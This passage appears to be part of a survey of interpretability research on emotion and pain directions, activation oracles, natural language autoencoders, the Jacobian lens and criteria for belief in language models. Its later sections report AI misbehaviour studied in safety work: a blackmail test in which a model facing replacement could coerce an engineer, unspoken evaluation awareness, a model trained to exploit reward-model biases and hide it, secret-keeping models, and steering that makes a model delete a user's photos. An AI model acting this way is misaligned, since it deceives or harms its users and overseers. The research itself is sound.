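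In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the part of the study that maps how the emotion directions relate to each other, using Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant and 205,200 newly generated stories. The direction along which the emotions varied most correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. This organization of emotions therefore does not depend on giving a model an assistant's character. Some of it does not depend on the model's layers either, because the starting vectors of the stories' tokens alone gave a correlation of 0.48.

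*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how well vocabulary alone predicts a story's emotion by representing each story as the average of its word vectors. Claude's stories never name their emotion, but a story about desperation still mentions arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages. On new topics, the averaged vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for guessing among the 12 emotions. Decoding an emotion from a story is therefore weak evidence that the model represents more than the meanings of individual words. Averaged word vectors cannot explain the steering results, or why the "afraid" direction responded to a larger dose of Tylenol in an otherwise identical message.

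Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, ran into the same problem with a simpler task. Gemma-2-9B chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. The prompt also says either that choosing 3 will cause pain or that choosing 2 will bring pleasure. The model almost never chose 3 when told it would cause pain. Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly in the earliest layers, which is unsurprising because one set contains the word "pain" and the other "pleasure". Steering along the direction from "pain" to "pleasure" shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3. But the pain prompts single out 3 and the pleasure prompts single out 2, so the direction may partly represent the number.

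### Hidden valence

Berg and Kaiser designed an experiment in which the visible text cannot reveal the valence. They built a valence direction from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, after removing the ten directions along which neutral passages vary most.

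The model then "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about each visit. In the first version, Berg and Kaiser steered the model along the valence direction during its visits to one of the zones. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. More positive steering made the model choose the steered zone more often, but steering also changed what the model wrote. Under negative steering, OLMo-2-32B described a silence so heavy that it seemed to crush its chest, which would give any reader a reason to choose the other zone.

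In the second version, the model wrote all its passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again and steered only during the passages about one zone. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which attention consults when it processes later tokens. Steering changes this store, known as the KV cache, but leaves every visible word the same. The researchers turned the steering off before the final question and measured

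effect = log(P(steered zone) / P(other zone)) with the steered cache − the same quantity with the unsteered cache.

For example, if steering changed the odds in favor of a zone from 1:1 to 2:1, the effect would be log 2, or about 0.69.

In OLMo-2-32B, the effect rose steadily as the steering became more positive. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centered near zero. Directions for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor or fast and slow also had smaller effects, so a meaningful change in the activations is not enough to produce the full effect. Most models could still repeat word for word what they had written about a zone, which suggests that the steering had not erased or rewritten their record of the text.

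This effect was clear in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the models would rather avoid, and combined the two questions into one measure. In all seven models, the valence direction had a larger effect on this measure than any of 24 random directions. But in Qwen3-32B the result came entirely from the question about avoiding a zone, and in Gemma the effect shrank at the strongest doses, where the model tended to reject whichever zone the researchers had steered. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma-3-27B's choices almost completely, so its null result probably does not mean that it has no evaluative representations, though it does limit how widely the hidden effect applies.

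The effect was nearly absent in the base OLMo model and grew mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. The valence direction hardly changed between training stages. Training seems to have connected an existing representation of valence to the model's choices.

To test whether the effect depends on the model itself being the visitor, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the passages about her visits. In the three models they tested, the effect on the model's own choice was 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as large as when the model was the visitor. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. But steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been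 to either zone, by at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. The model seems to store the valence mainly as a property of the place, rather than as a memory of how it felt there.

Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed steering from its next response, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% under weaker negative steering, compared with about 7% when steered in random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. When given a tool to apply positive steering to itself, the model used it in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% when the researchers had imposed no steering. The model could read what it had written under steering in these tests, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

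### The pain direction

*The Pain Axis* tests whether pain has its own direction by contrasting sentences about five kinds of pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, with control sentences about things like fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. In all 25 models, the resulting direction separated new pain sentences from the controls with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Its cosine similarity with a direction for negative emotion was only 0.21, partly because subtracting controls that contain negative emotion removes whatever pain shares with it. When the pain direction was computed against neutral sentences alone, the similarity was 0.77.

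*World Properties without World Models* reports that averaged word vectors separate the same sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. But they do not reproduce the gap of 1.03 standard deviations between harm to the model and a user's suffering. In four sets of word vectors, that gap was between −0.44 and +0.30. The reading also fell by about 0.45 when users aimed the same insults at themselves instead of the model.

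Steering along the direction makes models write that they are worthless or have failed, but rarely that their body hurts. It also changes the choices they make. The table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned to stop automatically denying that it has feelings, pressed a harmful button instead of a harmless one. The model was promised no benefit for pressing the harmful button.

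| Harmful choice and alternative | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Animals in pain usually try to relieve it. The October 2026 version of the paper reports no such relief-seeking in models, although an earlier title said that they "act to relieve" the harm. Given a choice between a button labelled as relieving its pain and one that did nothing, the model pressed the relief button 56% of the time with steering and 86% without. The steered model does not appear to prefer harm either, since on 52% of prompts it named the harmful button both when asked which would be better to press and when asked which would be worse. Steering seems to draw the model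 towards the harmful option whatever the question, and this effect appears only in a narrow range of steering strengths.

The direction also seems unnecessary for the models' ordinary replies. When the researchers removed it from the weights, 24 of the 25 models answered hostile messages essentially as before. This is weak evidence that the direction doesn't affect behavior, because the models had shown no distress that removing it could reduce.

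*The Pain Axis* also tested whose pain the direction represents. The gap between harm to the model and the other speaker's suffering remained intact when the researchers told the model that it was Marie Curie, a talking teapot or a masochist. It also remained when the user and assistant swapped roles and the researchers took the reading just before the user's reply, but it shrank to about a fifth of its size when the lines belonged to characters in a novel. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever is about to speak. If it instead measured what the active persona dislikes, it should have changed for the masochist, as the preference vector did for the evil persona. However, the researchers could not tell whether a one-line introduction was enough for the models to adopt a character.

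### What remains open about experience

Gilg and colleagues point out that, in some theories of consciousness, evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for anything to feel good or bad to a being. If such a theory is right, finding a preference vector in a model removes one reason for ruling out experience, but does not show that the model has any.

Berg and Kaiser argue from a comparison with animals. Researchers infer that a state is bad for an animal when the animal avoids places associated with the state, works to escape it and has learned to do so through reward. OLMo-2-32B did something similar in each respect. The comparison is weakest on who is affected. An animal learns to avoid a place because of what happened to the animal itself there, but the models' choices changed just as much when Maya was the visitor.

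A model might also represent pain without being in pain, as a reader does when a character in a novel breaks a leg. *The Pain Axis* leaves open whether steering puts the model in a pain-like state, activates its concept of its own pain or makes it play a character who suffers. The models' statements about themselves cannot settle this. In one of Berg and Kaiser's transcripts, OLMo wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and, in the same turn, used the tool to remove negative steering. Training could have produced both the denial and the action.

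It is also unclear who would have the experience. Gilg and colleagues suggest that if anything here has welfare, it is more likely to be a persona than the model, because welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences and a model's preferences change with its persona. Nobody has yet found a representation of valence that applies only to the model itself.

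## Can a model's beliefs be read out in words?

Researchers use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true or which task a model prefers. Someone who wants to know why a model suddenly answered an English question in Russian may not know what to probe for. This is why researchers have developed several newer methods to try to turn activations into words.

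In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes what a method for reading out a model's beliefs in words would ideally produce. A proposition is something that can be true or false, for example that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.5. Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining AI systems through these attitudes.

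Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to read out a model's beliefs. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the model believes a proposition or has it as a goal. For example, a model may believe that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, or it may aim to bring this about.

Chalmers wants to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. No log could be complete, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the currently active attitudes, or the most significant ones.

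Existing methods are far from reading out a model's beliefs in words. A truth probe measures something like belief, but only for statements that someone supplies, and it doesn't measure goals. Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country. They could then read off "Greg lives in Italy", but only because they had chosen that kind of fact in advance. Sparse autoencoders can list concepts that nobody asked about, but they don't show how the concepts combine. A model's written reasoning is in full sentences, but it often misstates why the model gave an answer.

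### Asking questions about an activation

One way to put an activation into words is to give it to another language model and ask about it. Patchscopes, an early method, needs no training. The researcher inserts the activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model complete it.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, a question about it and the correct answer. The target model processes the prompt while the researchers record its activations. The model being trained then receives the activations and a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns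 to produce the answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They added seven classification tasks, with questions such as "Is this statement true?", and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations, for which any text can supply examples. They call the resulting models activation oracles. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v. Early in the oracle's layers, the researchers change the placeholder's own activation h to

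h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling means that the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their hardest tests on models that they had not used to train their oracles. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, a model followed hidden instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracles scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that only prompt the model, for example by starting a sentence with "The secret is", scored highest on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

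The oracles often guess wrong, and they are not trained to express doubt. LatentQA has also been hard to reuse. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it as a baseline from the released code and checkpoint.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A model that describes another model's activations also has knowledge of its own. Suppose the target model reads "United States" and the describing model correctly says that the currency is the dollar. The describing model may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activation and supplied the dollar itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) designed three controls for this problem.

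The simplest check is to give a describing model the original text instead of the activations. On six kinds of fact, including currencies and athletes' sports, a LatentQA model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% from the activations. The ordinary Llama model scored the same from the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the score was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations.

A second control tests whether the activations could serve only as a copy of the input text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had the ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. The Llama model did at least as well as LatentQA on four of the six kinds of fact. So a high score on these tests may show only that the input can be recovered from the target model's activations.

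The third control gives the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, then recorded its activations and asked the describing model about six attributes, such as a person's favorite food. In the first version, the attributes suited the names, so a describing model could guess a country from a name that sounded typical of it. The second version shuffled the attributes, and the third used made-up names and made-up attributes. In a final test, they taught the made-up facts to the describing model instead of the target model.

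| Which facts, and who learned them | LatentQA accuracy across the six attributes |
|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names, target only | 1% to 72% |
| Shuffled attributes, target only | 0% to 8% |
| Made-up names and attributes, target only | 0% |
| Made-up names and attributes, describing model only | 12% to 45% |

The last row is the most damaging because the target knew none of these facts, so a faithful description could not have contained them. Guessing may account for part of the score, since a model that has learned the made-up world has a limited set of answers to choose from.

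Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, which had not been trained on the facts. Accuracy in the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. It reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5, although the broader mixture made no clear difference in that model. The oracles could only guess the facts or get them from the activations, so the improvement is evidence that they read the activations, as is the secret-word result. The low scores may partly reflect weaknesses in the target models, which correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

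### Describing an activation by rebuilding it

A question can also put an answer into the oracle's mouth. An oracle that has to say whether a model thinks its user is Russian may simply find "yes" plausible. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic released in May 2026, need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Training repeats four steps:

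1. The target model reads a piece of text. The researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. They insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in the place where a token's starting vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where h was recorded, reads the description and nothing else. It outputs an estimate ĥ.
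4. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖². Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it. The verbalizer's output is a choice of words, which regression cannot adjust, so it learns by reinforcement. In the open-model version, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

Progress is measurable as the fraction of variance explained,

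FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation).

Plain copies of the target model wrote nonsense when they first received activations. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model "must be thinking about" where each snippet ends. Training both copies on these summaries first gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

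The error term doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The verbalizer also sometimes quotes the input.

A false description can also allow accurate reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korean dynasties. The reconstructor will learn to associate the name with Korean court history and rebuild the activation accurately, even when the text never mentions the king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation.

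True information can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove that for activations of length 1, the lowest average error that a description allows is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero. The error is still 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by being more informative.

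### How accurate are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. In each task, another model had to work out the answer from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's increase in classification accuracy from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tests don't satisfy Li and colleagues' first control.

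The researchers found little sign that the descriptions hid information in a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its passages or translating it into French barely reduced the FVE. However, the descriptions often contained invented details. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. They could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's thinking.

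Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and compared each one with the text that the target model had processed.

| Target model | Accuracy of classifications from the description | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
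| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Some claims counted as unsupported may correctly report something the model inferred but the text didn't state. Others are errors, though a description that contains errors can still be useful. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names, all wrong, but it did capture that the text was giving someone's real name.

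The two teams found different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. But when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In their own variant, the reconstructor uses the description to clean up a noisy copy of the activation. This variant kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in false claims.

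Rewarding accuracy directly also helps when it is done late in training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model score the claims against the text during a short final phase of training, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used this scoring from the start, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

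Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate its behavior. An early version sometimes replied in Russian, Korean or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In five such conversations, the language of the coming reply appeared repeatedly in the descriptions well before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Researchers can inspect these faulty examples directly, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

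A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is harder to confirm. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

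Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings move when the belief should. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. They then compared conditions in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both of the sessions concerned were about designing tests. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion.
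- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from a prompt announcing a test and a matched control prompt. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

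Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it must be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts or of benchmark formatting would respond in the same way to all three changes. The steering result is also weakened by Noël's finding that directions for test awareness depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to find them. The percentages are useful only for comparing conditions, because flagging a transcript on any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion.

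Editing a description tests more directly whether its content affects the model's behavior. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Nothing in the edit specified which number to give, so the steering probably acted on something earlier than the choice of answer. That could be a belief about the reward, as the researchers think, or just a representation of the instructions. The original behavior was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

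### Do the descriptions add anything to the transcript?

Another test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard it is to rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fabricated documents, supposedly from Oxford, about 52 biases in the reward models that score replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI agents with access to an NLA could work out the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

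However, the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so its weights already contained the story. NLAs trained on a later layer also started as copies, but their output mentioned individual biases and not reward models. The activation must therefore influence which topics appear in the verbalizer's output. It could still be acting as a cue, with the verbalizer filling in the details from its weights.

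Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original NLAs, looked for information that a model can't report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would not obviously produce this advantage. But the verbalizer initially trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned from them to draw inferences that Qwen does not normally put into words. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the attributes much better than Qwen from the text alone, so this test can reveal less unreported information in more capable models.

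Auditors often want to know why a model did something, and the results on this question are less encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, then used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and none of their improvements to the NLA raised it. They cite a study by Karvonen and three colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

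### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, does without a describing model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that if a model can report a concept, the concept's representation should make the related words more likely at some later point. To find such representations, the researchers compute how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final layer's activation at the same and later positions t′. They average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

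J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

This average is a table of numbers with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. An activation is multiplied by this table and then put through the model's usual last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to give a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to mention a concept from how a particular sentence uses it. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and the "J-space" is the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions.

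In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the lens for open models, gives the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing the intermediate step, "spider".

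Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on the words the model might produce, so using them to steer its words proves little. They therefore tested whether the J-space also affects anything else. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but had difficulty with more complex reasoning without writing out the steps. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. This is stronger evidence than a description that mentions a test, because it links the representation to the model's behavior.

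A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement.

These results support the paper's comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that people can report information and reason with it once it enters a store shared by many brain processes. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also see several close similarities in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues make no claim about whether the model experiences anything.

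Because the lens is a fixed calculation, it can't invent an Oxford study or a singer's name, but it produces only single words. It misses many concepts that take more than one token. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word. It also leaves out the structure that Chalmers asks for, so "fake" could mean that the model believes it is in a test, that it is considering the possibility, or that a story it is reading involves a forgery.

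## When does an internal representation count as a belief?

Reading a belief from activations assumes that a language model can have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that the model on its own cannot, at least in the full sense of the word. He distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from a chatbot or other system that contains it. The bare-bones model makes "Neil Armstrong" a likely continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and "the Shire" a likely continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". It performs the same operation in both cases, even though the first is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel. Similarly, it has learned that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", which is different from knowing that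 Burundi is south of Rwanda. In Shanahan's view, the model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does, and an encyclopedia does not literally believe what it contains.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that, because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens go together.

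Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's training goal does not determine how the system meets it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies because they help her make money. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they ended up with many true beliefs. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text, such as the next line of a physics textbook.

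The Othello model is a small-scale example. It was trained only to predict moves, but it learned to represent the board and use that representation. This counts against Shanahan's strongest claim, that the mechanisms inside a bare-bones model cannot be sensitive to whether its words are true. But the reply shows only that a predictor could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite evolutionary models in which organisms gain nothing by forming beliefs, so we can only find out by experiment whether predicting text favors forming them.

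Shanahan later narrowed the disagreement in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), explaining that the original paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate and did not mean that a next-word predictor can never have beliefs. For Shanahan, the word applies most naturally to a creature that finds things out and then acts differently. A person can check whether a pot is full by looking, but a text-only chatbot cannot. The word becomes more appropriate as a system gains vision, web access, the ability to run code and finally a body. By this standard, it suits current AI agents better than it suited the chatbots of 2022.

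### Four requirements

Economists can measure people's degrees of belief with bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which cannot collect winnings and may have no desire for money. But researchers can record and alter every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement more or less fully.

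Accuracy means that the representation correctly marks statements as true or false on subjects where the model should have learned the facts. Researchers can test this by applying a probe to settled, well-known statements. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since misleading training data could give a model reasonable but false ones. They required truth instead because it is easier to check and because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. A translator who meets an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things like whether it is raining, though not necessarily about monetary policy.

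One of Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments produced a probe that fails this requirement. They fitted CCS to plain statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation, using activations from LLaMA 30b. The loss was close to zero, at most 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe had learned to detect negation instead of truth. In the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones.

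Accuracy alone is too weak a criterion for belief. Researchers can test it only on questions with undisputed answers, not on questions such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. On undisputed questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify, so a representation could be accurate by tracking one of those instead.

Coherence means that the representation follows the rules of logic or probability, and that rewording a claim doesn't change the reading. If a probe marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also correctly judge combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", whichever half comes first. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number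 of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent representation cannot assign a high probability to both. The early probes that could not handle negation are not coherent in this sense.

Coherence alone is too weak because the opinions of a consistent character obey the same rules. Levinstein and Herrmann add a more general argument. For any statement x and any property, such as being commonly believed,

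P(x is true and commonly believed) + P(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1.

A probe could therefore track "true and commonly believed" on plain sentences and still give each statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, but only by applying a different rule to the negated sentences. If it applied the same rule to both, an obscure truth and its negation would both score 0, because the truth is not commonly believed and the negation is not true. This makes obscure statements a stricter test of coherence than famous ones.

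Coherence also applies to degrees of belief, but a probe's probabilities may not match the model's. Suppose a CCS probe gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4. These add up to 1, but the confidence term of the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty regardless of the model's degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing probes on statements with known chances. After a prompt about drawing a ball from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the probe should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4.

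Uniformity means that the same decoding rule works across topics. Researchers can test this by, for example, fitting a probe to statements about cities and applying it to statements about plants. A representation is not uniform if it works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities, or if it uses the same direction for both topics but reverses which end means "true".

Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use the beliefs they had found in one subject to read those in another. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the methods available. If the truth of complex sentences became readable only in later layers, the representation could still be highly uniform as long as researchers could predict which layer. Uniformity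 alone, like accuracy alone, is not enough to identify a belief, because a probe that detects widely accepted claims could work equally well in every subject.

A representation meets the use criterion if the model relies on it to choose its output, as a person relies on a belief to choose an action. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether someone should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper. This is a stricter test than steering a model to write TRUE or FALSE, because the belief has to combine with a goal, here staying dry.

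A probe can meet the other requirements and fail this one. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about whether a stock will rise, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever he says. These forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe is trained to output correct labels, so it may convert information in the activations into correct answers that the model never uses.

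Being used by the model is also not enough to make a representation a belief, since a model uses many representations that are not beliefs, such as whether a noun is plural. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word, but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, because a model can use a true belief to inform or to mislead.

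A representation that meets all four requirements may still not be a belief. For example, a representation of what a well-informed writer would say could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and it would be useful for predicting text. To distinguish such a representation from a belief, researchers need tasks in which the model does something other than write like an informed person, such as playing a liar or choosing an action.

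The four requirements also cover only a single moment, whereas people expect beliefs to persist until there is a reason to change them. In the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E replaces the probability of x with the probability of x given E, so information irrelevant to x leaves its probability unchanged. Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text changed truth scores. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a requirement of stability over time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strength of a single belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs. It treats perfect coherence as a standard to measure models against, so a model that falls short may still have beliefs.

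### A test of all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the four requirements with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate across models, and training the probes on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across topics. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state's role makes it a belief.

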